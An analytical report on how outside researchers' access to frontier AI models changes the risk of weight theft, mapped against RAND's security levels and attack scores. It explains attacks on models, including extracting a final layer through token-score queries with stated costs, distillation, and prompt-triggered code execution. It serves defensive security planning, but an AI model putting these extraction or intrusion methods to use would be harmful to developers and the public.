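# Which Weight-Theft Risks Outside Researcher Access Opens, by Security Level

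## RAND's five security levels and its list of 38 attacks

Outside researcher access means that the developer of an AI model lets people who do not work for it study the model more closely than ordinary customers can, often before release. The researchers may want to test a safety claim, look for dangerous abilities or find out how the model arrives at its answers. They need some path to the computers that hold the model, and a thief may be able to use the same path. Whether this access makes the model easier to steal depends on the kind of access and on the attacker, since a foreign intelligence agency may be able to exploit a route that no amateur could.

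### Weights and their value to a thief

A language model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without the developer. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes of storage.

Training a model's weights is expensive, but using them costs very little. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture,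 which specifies how the weights fit together. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The stolen copy then runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study on the theft of research methods, points out that stolen weights give whoever obtains them a working capability at once, while a training recipe is useful only to a group with the computers, data and engineers to carry it out. A developer also cannot take back leaked weights. By early 2024, Nevo and colleagues knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked permanently. They cite press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

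The defender also has some advantages. A weight file of several terabytes is hard to steal unnoticed, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Most people who use a model need only its answers, so a developer can let them query it through an interface without giving them access to the weights.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

A defence can only be judged against a particular attacker, so Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five classes by people, time, money and starting position. They call the scale "operational capacity" and label the classes OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

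| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access to the organisation | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
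| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but real access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | SL4 |
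| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than actors. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

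Each level is defined by the attackers a system can likely stop, such as amateurs at SL1 and syndicates and insiders at SL3. The definitions of the top two levels are more qualified. SL4 covers "most" standard state operations, and SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority ones.

For each level, Nevo and colleagues also drew up a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that experts considered the minimum. Each benchmark includes all those below it. SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using a standard cloud provider and commercial security products with some care. At SL2, the company does the fundamentals thoroughly and keeps weights on servers, never on laptops. SL3 reduces the number of ways to reach the weights and requires two independent layers of defence, each of which must hold if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four such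 layers and moves the critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 requires eight and keeps all weights not used in production on a network with no connection to the outside world. The benchmarks are an aid to judgement, and RAND says they are not a compliance standard.

The threat model first includes insiders at SL3, even though Nevo and colleagues count them among the biggest risks for an SL2 system. They put a disgruntled employee in the same class as a ten-person criminal gang because robust defence against either costs about the same, not because the two use similar methods. The SL3 benchmark's defences against insiders include reducing the number of people who can reach the weights, hardening the interfaces they use and adding background checks.

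RAND defines amateurs, lone professionals and outside gangs as starting with no access to the organisation. Although RAND does not draw this consequence, that is no longer true of a researcher once a developer gives them an account, a building pass or a file, nor of anyone who steals the account or recruits its owner. A developer with SL2 security that grants such access has taken on something like an insider, and the SL2 benchmark makes no provision for insiders.

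Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SL5, the highest level, was "currently not possible". They thought that no developer could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the missing measures might take five years to develop and put in place, probably with help from national security agencies. A first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which takes the term "SL5" from RAND, has since appeared. RAND has kept the scheme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker classes and levels unchanged, except that they rename the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research methods.

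### Nine categories of attack

Nevo and colleagues then list about 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully on a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that remain secret. The vectors fall into nine categories, and nearly all the examples come from outside AI.

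| Category | Vectors | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after the fix came out |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An attacker got into Uber in 2022 with deceptive messages aimed at particular people |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a firm that vouched for the identity of websites, produced false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
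| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | A Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street with a copy of the airport's confidential security measures on it |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | An attacker worded requests to MathGPT, which used GPT-3 to turn questions into program code, so that the code opened up the application's private settings |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | The security firm ESET identified 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach networks with no internet connection |
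| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Thieves entered the network of the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who spied from within US intelligence for well over a decade, on the strength of her views on US policy in Central America |

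Most of these attacks are steps in a longer operation. An attacker might use a stolen password to enter a network and a software flaw to reach a server, and would still have to move terabytes of data out. Even so, Nevo and colleagues warn that vulnerability to a single attack vector can in most cases compromise an organisation's security, because attacks from different categories often provide separate routes to the weights. Keeping out malicious code does not stop a bribed employee or protect a forgotten copy of the weights. At any given level, security is limited by the easiest remaining route, and improvements elsewhere do not help until the developer closes it.

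### How experts scored the attacks

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts to find out which attackers can use which vectors. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six came from national security agencies and six from the information security industry. The other six were four independent AI experts who had once worked at leading AI organisations and two specialists in insider threats. The experts first gave their estimates. RAND then showed them provisional scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where experts debated the scores.

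The published figures are a rounded centre of expert opinion, not a true average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. RAND overruled an expert only if they called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times.

A feasibility score runs from 1 to 5 and stands for a probability:

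| Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | Over 80% |

The probability refers to a single operation by an arbitrary attacker in the class against an arbitrary target. It depends on whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to proceed given the cost and danger. Military takeover therefore scores low even for states whose soldiers could easily seize a data centre, presumably because few governments would risk the retaliation.

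An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed, and Nevo and colleagues note that many attempts raise the chance that one does. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Even at 5 per cent per attempt, the chance over twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A low score can therefore understate the overall risk to a developer that many groups want to rob.

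### From a score to a security level

In its benchmarks, RAND places the defences against a vector at the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. This level is called the vector's first level of concern.

In an armed break-in, trained agents force their way into a facility. Nevo and colleagues score this attack 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. OC4 is the lowest class to score above 1, so the attack first becomes a concern at SL4. A developer that aims only to stop criminals and insiders can set it aside, but one that aims for SL4 has to defend against it. The SL4 benchmark requires guards and electronic systems on every route to the machines, so that no one person or pair can get in without further approval. SL5 requires still more guarding because the score rises from 2 to 4.

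Guards themselves appear much earlier, at SL1, because standard cloud providers already employ them. RAND adjusted the benchmarks over several rounds of consultation rather than applying the rule mechanically, to account for how measures work together and the need for more than one layer of defence.

Under this rule, ten of the 38 vectors first become a concern at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. Nevo and colleagues do not print this tally, but it follows from their scores. They count eight attacks open only to OC4 and OC5, which fits the scores only if military takeover is left out. The biggest step by far is from SL2 to SL3, where bribery, extortion and direct physical access to machines all become concerns and insiders enter the threat model.

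### Limits of the scores

The experts assumed the victim was an average technology company with widely available protections, equivalent to SL1. They assumed a stronger defence only where the attack was aimed at defeating that defence, as with tamper-resistant hardware. An OC4 score is therefore the chance that a state agency succeeds against a company at SL1. The chance should be lower against a company that has implemented everything in the SL4 benchmark, but Nevo and colleagues give no figure for it. Their scores show where defence against a vector should begin, but not how much risk remains once the defence is in place. A developer at SL4 therefore cannot use their table to find how much risk a new access path for researchers would add.

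An attack counted as successful if it directly contributed to stealing the weights, even if the thief still needed several further steps. A flaw that let someone run code counted on a machine that led towards the weights, but not on a random office laptop with no useful permissions. A score of 5 is therefore not a forecast that the weights will be stolen. For example, a theft that needs three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, would succeed only about one time in three.

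The OC3 score for an attack reflects whichever actor in that mixed class is best at it, so a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether the danger comes from an outside gang or an employee. A researcher with an account on the developer's systems is more like the employee, so the OC3 score may be too high for that researcher on attacks that require a gang's resources.

The scores also date from 2024. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors whose nature could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. They gave reasons why their scores were, if anything, too low. Some attacks remain unknown to defenders, the public never hears of most advanced state operations, and a state that has already built a tool can reuse it at little extra cost. They also mostly assumed that the attacking state was foreign and acted in secret. A developer would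 find it much harder to defend against its own government if that government were prepared to use its powers at home.

The experts agreed far more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. They gave similar estimates for ordinary digital break-ins but very different ones for physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, human intelligence and side channels (leaks through heat, sound, power use and the like). Most agreed that nobody could say with confidence how feasible the AI-specific attacks were or would become. Opinions on one of these, recovering weights from a model's answers, ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

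The experts were split in the same way over the security levels. Nearly everyone accepted the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. At the top of the scale, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number was cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. These disagreements make the first level of concern a more reliable guide at SL1 to SL3 than at SL4 and SL5, and a less certain one for attacks through the model itself at any level.

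### The places where a model needs protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it made sense to consider the protection of weights place by place because weights, unlike ideas, sit in definite places. Nevo and colleagues name five environments. The first is training, and the second is the research environment, where staff do things like fine-tuning a finished model (training it further for some purpose). The third is internal deployment, the organisation's own use of the model. The fourth is public API deployment, in which customers' programs send requests to the model over the internet through an application programming interface. This includes token probabilities (the likelihoods the model assigns to possible next words) and fine-tuning by customers. The fifth is on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently.

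The scheme already includes outsiders as customers and hosts. Nevo and colleagues also mention briefly that third-party auditors may have privileged access to internal networks, which an attacker could use to launch the next step of an attack. Their SL3 benchmark bars all third-party services from the weights, but it also requires the developer to bring in an elite outside team to simulate an attack, and to give that team the system's design, its code and a set of employee credentials. The study doesn't assign an environment or a grade to researchers who come to study the model rather than its defences. Finding the level at which their access becomes dangerous requires matching each kind of access to the vectors it opens.

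## Kinds of outside access and how to match them to attacks

Outside access ranges from a chat window to a file containing the whole model. Researchers began classifying the kinds of access in 2023, mainly to work out what outsiders need for their studies, and they treated security risk as one of the drawbacks. Their lists describe the kinds of access well but need some rearranging before anyone can use them to judge the risk of theft.

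### Nineteen forms of access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists 19 forms of access in five categories, and later schemes cite this list. Sampling means sending prompts and receiving outputs, perhaps with token probabilities or a choice of the algorithm that picks each token. Fine-tuning may use example answers, reinforcement learning or the researcher's own loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training). Inspecting means looking at the numbers inside the model, and modifying means changing them while it runs. The "meta" category covers the training data, versions of the model from different stages of training, families of related models and general facts about how the developer built the model.

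Bucknall and Trager list parameters, activations and gradients separately within the inspecting category, and the distinction matters for theft. The parameters are the weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from one input, and gradients are the adjustments training would make to the weights to improve the result on that input. A researcher who can read all the parameters can copy the model, but one who can read only activations would have to work backwards from them to recover the weights.

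Bucknall and Trager also point out that researchers can work with a model's internal values without seeing them. Someone can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the model from its activations, while the activations stay on the developer's side. In an ablation, the researcher sets part of the model to zero and observes how its behaviour changes, which doesn't require knowing the original values. A developer can therefore support deep research while sending the researcher fairly little data. It is unclear how much research can be done this way. One researcher they interviewed thought interpretability work (explaining how a model reaches its answers) still needed "full code access". Another thought some of it could proceed without exact values, and a third objected that any such arrangement would give away much of the architecture.

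To find out which kinds of research need which kinds of access, they analysed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Papers that evaluated models needed little beyond sampling and comparisons between related models. Almost three-quarters of those on alignment, or getting a model to behave as its users want, involved fine-tuning. Interpretability papers made the most use of model internals. None of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers relied solely on an API. The teams almost always studied their own organisation's models or openly released ones, so in 2023 there was very little experience of giving outsiders deep access to a closed model.

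Bucknall and Trager recommend giving each project the minimum access it needs and reserving more sensitive forms for researchers who have earned more trust. Their main security concern is proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who could misuse them. They do not grade the 19 forms of access by how much each would help someone steal model weights.

### Three access levels

More than two years later, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, condensed the possibilities into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They wanted to help define "appropriate access", a phrase in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time, which they first examine separately.

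| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, including the model's written reasoning; unfinished versions and versions without safety training; the option of switching off safety filters | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, the safety measures in place and how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
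| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tuning on the researcher's data, choice of sampling algorithm, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also non-public tool settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's own evaluations | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Also full access to activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities), fine-tuning with a custom loss function and direct access to the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and the rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

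A developer can mix the levels, for instance by giving deep access to the model while revealing little about its training. This also makes sense for security, because a researcher who reads a description of the training data may expose valuable secrets without bringing anyone closer to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 attack vectors against research methods, which can leak through conversations and documents as well as computers. In one of their examples, a developer protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 of their parallel scale.

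The separation is not perfect, though. At AL3, the information includes the internal rules that keep employees out of systems they don't need for their work. A thief who obtained those rules could probably tell which employees to bribe.

Longer access also raises the risk of theft more than Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. They describe longer evaluations as a strain on the developer's staff and a possible cause of release delays. Someone who steals an account that works for 20 business days has four times as long to use it as they would with a one-week account, which is what outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 received in 2025. The longer account also allows more queries, and some attacks depend on the number of queries.

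### Why three depths are too coarse for theft

AL3 does not include a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and logits, and they argue that white-box access is less risky if the parameters never leave the developer's servers and the researcher works through a controlled interface or on the premises. They warn that activations and gradients could help an evaluator reconstruct parameters. Even so, a thief who had only these outputs might fail to reconstruct the weights, while one who stole the file would not need to.

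The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, uses the same three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), but defines AL3 much more broadly. Its AL3 gives the evaluator full access to the weights as well as to activations, gradients and training data. Two developers could therefore both report that they grant AL3, even though one lets researchers read activations through an interface and the other lets them read the weights. For a thief, the difference between those two arrangements may well be larger than the difference between AL1 and the stricter version of AL3.

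The levels also grade only how far into the model a researcher can see. They do not cover where the researcher sits, who owns the computer, or whether the model can run programs during the test. A researcher who only types prompts is at AL1, even in a room next to the servers. Another researcher at AL1 may be testing an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that runs commands on a machine inside the developer's network. Both have shallow access to the model but are unusually close to the equipment that holds it.

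For theft, it makes more sense to classify access by what leaves the developer's control and what the researcher can reach in the process. This gives seven kinds of access: queries, agents that run code, fine-tuning, activations and gradients, work on the developer's premises, a copy of the weights, and secure enclaves (hardware-protected parts of a computer whose contents even its operator cannot see).

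### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues come closest to grading these cases by risk. Their Access–Risk Matrix sets eight types of access against eight types of harm, including model theft. They developed it with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and further consultations. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. The study covers only closed models and evaluators who are independent of governments. Google supported the project and has a stake in the subject, because it decides whether to give such evaluators access to its models. The study includes the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's.

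Each cell of the matrix has a rating or is marked not applicable. HIGH means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that an attack would be significantly harder without it. MED means that the access meaningfully helps but is not the primary mechanism, and LOW that its contribution is indirect or limited. For model theft, Hurel and colleagues give these ratings:

| Type of access | Rating for model theft | Reason |
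|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | MED | Distillation through systematic queries |
| Reading internals (activations, weights, architecture) | HIGH | Direct copying of the weights; theft of the architecture |
| Writing internals (changing activations or weights, fine-tuning) | MED | Copying the weights with the safety training removed |
| Configuration (system prompts, settings) | Not applicable | |
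| Training data | Not applicable | |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | |
| Environment and scaffolding (running code, network access, tools) | Not applicable | |
| Computing infrastructure | MED | Side-channel attacks on the machines that run the model |

In these ratings, model theft includes distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers. The MED rating for queries therefore mostly reflects the risk of imitation, not a moderate chance of losing the weights.

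The ratings are a useful first sorting, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to change. Hurel and colleagues drew on published research, reported incidents and the experts' advice, but they do not give numerical estimates or show how much the experts disagreed. RAND, by contrast, attached a range of probabilities to each of its scores.

### Gaps in the matrix

A rating in the matrix measures how much the access helps an attack, whoever the attacker is, so it doesn't show the security level at which the risk begins to matter. Queries and computing infrastructure are both rated MED for theft. In RAND's benchmarks, a cap on the number of queries per account, which would slow distillation, appears at SL3. Protection of the stored weights against eavesdropping and the simplest side-channel attacks appears only at SL4, and more advanced side-channel protection at SL5. A developer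 that wants to stop criminals and insiders would therefore have to address the query risk but could leave the infrastructure risk for later. Hurel and colleagues do name likely culprits for model theft (states and competitors), and a separate diagram in their study has an axis for the attacker's sophistication, but they don't include either in the ratings.

The HIGH rating for reading internals has a different problem, because its row covers both activations and weights. The rating is based on direct copying of the weights, which is possible for a researcher who can open the weight files but not for one who receives only a few selected activations. Hurel and colleagues place that more limited access at AL2 in the same row. The row for writing internals also mixes direct changes to the weights with fine-tuning, which can run entirely on the developer's computers and leave the result there.

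The "not applicable" rating for environment and scaffolding is the most surprising, because Hurel and colleagues include the ability to run code, reach a network and hold login tokens in that category. RAND's list includes prompt-triggered code execution, in which an attacker words a request so that the system runs a harmful program, and hunting for flaws in the machine-learning software around the model. Either may lead from a test environment to the servers that hold the weights. Hurel and colleagues rate the same row HIGH for access persistence because a hidden entrance in a connected tool could give an attacker a lasting foothold, but they do not consider what the attacker could reach from there.

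The matrix also conflicts in smaller ways with a companion table in the study, which lists the risks of each type of data. The table links training and evaluation data to model theft because they may support an attempt at replication, but the matrix marks theft as not applicable for both. The table also links environment and scaffolding to stolen credentials, and the matrix again marks the cell not applicable. The theft column also leaves out weights lost in other ways. For reading internals, the accidental exposure of a weight file through badly configured storage is rated HIGH in another column. Hurel and colleagues classify the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model as accidental exposure, although the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

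Finally, the matrix does not compare the risk from outside researchers with the risk that customer access already creates. Its example of distillation is OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied the abilities of OpenAI's models by sending large numbers of automated queries through the ordinary API, which is open to customers. If customers can already send these queries, giving an evaluator the same interface with the same limits adds hardly any risk.

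### The matching method

RAND's experts estimated what each class of attacker can do, and Hurel and colleagues estimated how much each type of access contributes to an attack. A developer needs both estimates to find the security level at which a type of access becomes dangerous, and can combine them as follows.

1. List the vectors that the access opens. Go through RAND's 38 and keep every one that becomes possible or easier, either for the researcher or for somebody who takes over the researcher's account. The list should include attacks on people and passwords as well as attacks through the model.
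2. Find each vector's first level of concern. Treat this as the latest point at which the vector matters, because an amateur or lone professional with a researcher's account may succeed with attacks that would otherwise be beyond them.
3. Ask which defences of that level the access removes or bypasses. A developer removes a defence if it lifts the query cap for a researcher, and it may have to, since Charnock and colleagues note that such caps can prevent statistically significant results. It bypasses a defence if it gives the researcher a path that does not run through it.
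4. Compare the new route with those already open through staff and customers. If 100,000 customers have the same interface, or several hundred employees have the same permissions, the researcher may add very little.
5. Name the binding weakness at each security level, and check whether the researcher's access is now part of it.

At a given security level, the binding weakness is the easiest route to the weights that is still open to the class of attacker that level should stop. The term builds on Nevo and colleagues' warning about separate routes to the weights. A route here means the whole chain of steps from the attacker's starting point to possession of the weights, and it may combine several of RAND's vectors.

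The easiest route deserves most of the attention. Suppose three independent routes would succeed with chances of 60, 20 and 10 per cent. An attacker who knows this and can make only one attempt will choose the 60 per cent route, so strengthening defences on the other two does not reduce the risk. An attacker who can try all three has a total chance of 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 71 per cent. Closing both harder routes lowers that chance only to 60 per cent, while closing just the easiest lowers it to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent.

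Giving researchers access can change which attack route is easiest, because a stolen researcher's account can replace a step in the attack. If it replaces one of three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of a theft rises from about 34 to 49 per cent. The attacker still has to steal the account, so this helps only if stealing it is easier than the step it replaces. The steps in real attacks are rarely independent, and nobody has measured these probabilities for a developer at SL3 or above. The arithmetic can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but ranking the routes remains a matter of judgement.

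### An example: accounts that can open the weight files

Suppose a developer gives five outside researchers remote accounts that let them open the weight files on its servers. In Bucknall and Trager's terms, the researchers can inspect the parameters. The files are not supposed to leave the servers. Several attack vectors would apply, including extortion and stolen passwords, but bribery is enough to show the method.

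Bribery first becomes a concern at SL3 in RAND's scores. To counter it, the SL3 benchmark requires authorised users to work with the weights only through a software interface that makes copying difficult. It also requires strict control over who may use the interface, for instance by having more than one person approve sensitive actions, and a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers' accounts bypass the interface. The developer could still require a second person's approval and monitor the accounts, but its insider-threat programme may be poorly suited to the five researchers, because they work for another organisation and the developer may know little about their debts, loyalties or other employers. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening for evaluators, with the two organisations jointly responsible for it.

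How much this matters depends on what the staff can already access. If 200 employees at an SL2 developer can open the same files, the five researchers increase the number of people worth bribing by 2.5 per cent. RAND also estimates that the attackers SL2 should stop have at most a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with bribery, so the main weakness is probably something else, perhaps a stolen password or an out-of-date server. Withdrawing the researchers' accounts would do little for this developer's security.

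Suppose a developer has otherwise reached SL3. It has cut its authorised employees to 20, all of whom go through the restricted interface. None of these employees can simply copy the files, but each of the five researchers might be able to. For a criminal group with money to spend, a researcher is now a better target than any employee, and the researchers' accounts are the developer's weakest point. The developer can fix this without ending the research by moving the five behind the same interface. A bribed researcher could then do no more than a bribed employee, although the developer would still have 25 people to watch instead of 20.

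The starting level for bribery and the SL3 defences come from RAND, and the staff numbers are invented. RAND does not match researchers' accounts to bribery, judge which defences such accounts bypass, or compare researchers with staff. Those steps are inferences, as is the conclusion that the same five accounts are a minor addition at SL2 and the weakest point at SL3. The inference is fairly secure here because an account that can open a file clearly bypasses a rule against opening it. It is weaker where a thief would have to reconstruct the weights from answers or activations, because RAND's experts were unsure how feasible attacks through the model are.

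## Query access: prompts, outputs and token probabilities

With query access, a researcher sees only the model's answers, sometimes with token probabilities, and the weights never leave the developer's servers. A thief who has only this access can still try two things. One is model extraction, which means working out the weights themselves from the answers. The other is distillation, which imitates the model by training another on its answers. Either can run through somebody else's account, so it also matters how easily a thief can take one over. Nevo and colleagues scored the four relevant attack vectors as follows:

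| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | First level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | SL3 |
| Social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Exposed credentials (passwords or keys left where others can find them) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |

By these scores, even an amateur has a fair chance of stealing an account, but only a state agency has more than a slim chance of using one to get the weights out.

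### How token scores reveal the final layer

The best evidence on extraction comes from Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), who recovered weights from OpenAI's commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Their attack starts from a network's output, whereas earlier attacks started from the input and worked forwards.

The last step in a language model is a multiplication. By then the model has condensed the prompt into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state, and *h* is the model's width. It multiplies this list by a matrix **W**, the final layer, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary and *h* columns. The result is one score, or logit, per token:

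scores = **W** · g(p)

Here g(p) is the hidden state for the prompt p. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA models have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so a few thousand numbers determine all 32,000 scores. If a model had a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two, each reply would give three scores, which could be plotted as a point in space, and all the points would lie on one plane. Two replies would normally be enough to determine the plane, and the scores in every later reply would be a combination of the scores in those two.

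An attacker can use this to find the width by sending more than *h* random prompts, stacking the lists of scores into a table and counting how many lists are independent of one another. This number, the table's rank, equals *h* in practice for all but unusual models. Rounding makes the count unreliable, so Carlini and colleagues computed the table's singular values, which measure how much the replies vary in each independent direction, and looked for the sharpest drop. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, they saw no drop with fewer than 2,048 replies, and with more, the number of significant values stopped growing at 2,048. The estimate was off by at most one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

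The same calculation also recovers the final layer itself, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way. More queries cannot fully resolve the mixture, because a developer could rotate the hidden state and rotate the final layer to compensate without changing any answer. Allowing for this ambiguity, the reconstruction was very close to the true weights, and a randomly initialised layer was 100 to 500 times further from them.

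Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned the full list of scores. Several returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. OpenAI accepted up to 300 such biases per request, each between −100 and 100. An attacker could therefore push chosen tokens to the top of the list, read off their values and subtract the bias. If each reply shows five tokens and one serves as a common reference, each request gives four new scores, so a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 requests. Finding only the width *h* takes fewer requests, because scores for slightly more than *h* tokens are enough.

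With this method, the team recovered the whole final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 and confirmed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI had approved the extraction beforehand, and the team deleted the data afterwards. The interfaces to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness. Both companies have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

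### Why the method stops at one layer

Extraction scores 1 for amateurs, even though they can easily afford twenty dollars, because that buys only the final layer, which is a small part of the model and can't be run on its own. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 10,000, the final layer holds a billion weights, or one thousandth of a trillion-weight model. The width hints at the model's overall size, which a competitor may find useful.

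The step before the last layer is not a single multiplication, so the trick with independent lists doesn't work there. Researchers have recovered whole networks by other means, but those networks were small and mostly used ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. An attacker who can change the input by tiny amounts can find the thresholds and calculate the weights from them. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why this fails on a commercial language model. Its input consists of tokens, which nobody can change by a tiny amount. The model uses functions other than ReLU and has components, such as attention, that the known attacks cannot handle. It is also orders of magnitude larger than any network researchers have extracted, and its outputs have limited precision.

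The main exception is a model that is already mostly public. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2021 attack that extracted the private final layer of an otherwise public model. A developer that has only fine-tuned an openly released model has much less to hide, so an attacker would need to recover much less from the model's answers.

Researcher access can undo part of the providers' fixes, because Charnock and colleagues' AL3 includes the full list of logits, which no commercial service returned. In the example above, a researcher with such access could recover the final layer from little more than 10,000 prompts, and so could anyone who stole the researcher's account. This would expose a fact about the model's design and a thousandth of its weights.

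### How much the answers can carry

Recovering a model with a trillion one-byte weights, or one terabyte, exactly from its text output would take at least about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, or about two bytes, and recovering a terabyte of arbitrary data requires at least a terabyte of output. A research project that uses a billion tokens receives at most about two gigabytes, or 0.2 per cent of that amount. The useful amount is smaller still, because much of any text is predictable and adds nothing about the weights.

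But a thief may not need an exact copy. RAND points out that models still perform decently with each weight rounded to four bits. In a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many specialised parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. On that assumption, the billion tokens carry 2 per cent of what the thief needs.

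Full token scores change the count far more. A list of 100,000 scores at two bytes each takes up 200 kilobytes per token. Most of this is redundant, because the list is determined by *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. With a width of 10,000, each token provides about 20 kilobytes of new data. Fifty million tokens provide a terabyte, and a billion provide 20 terabytes, which is twenty times the size of the whole model.

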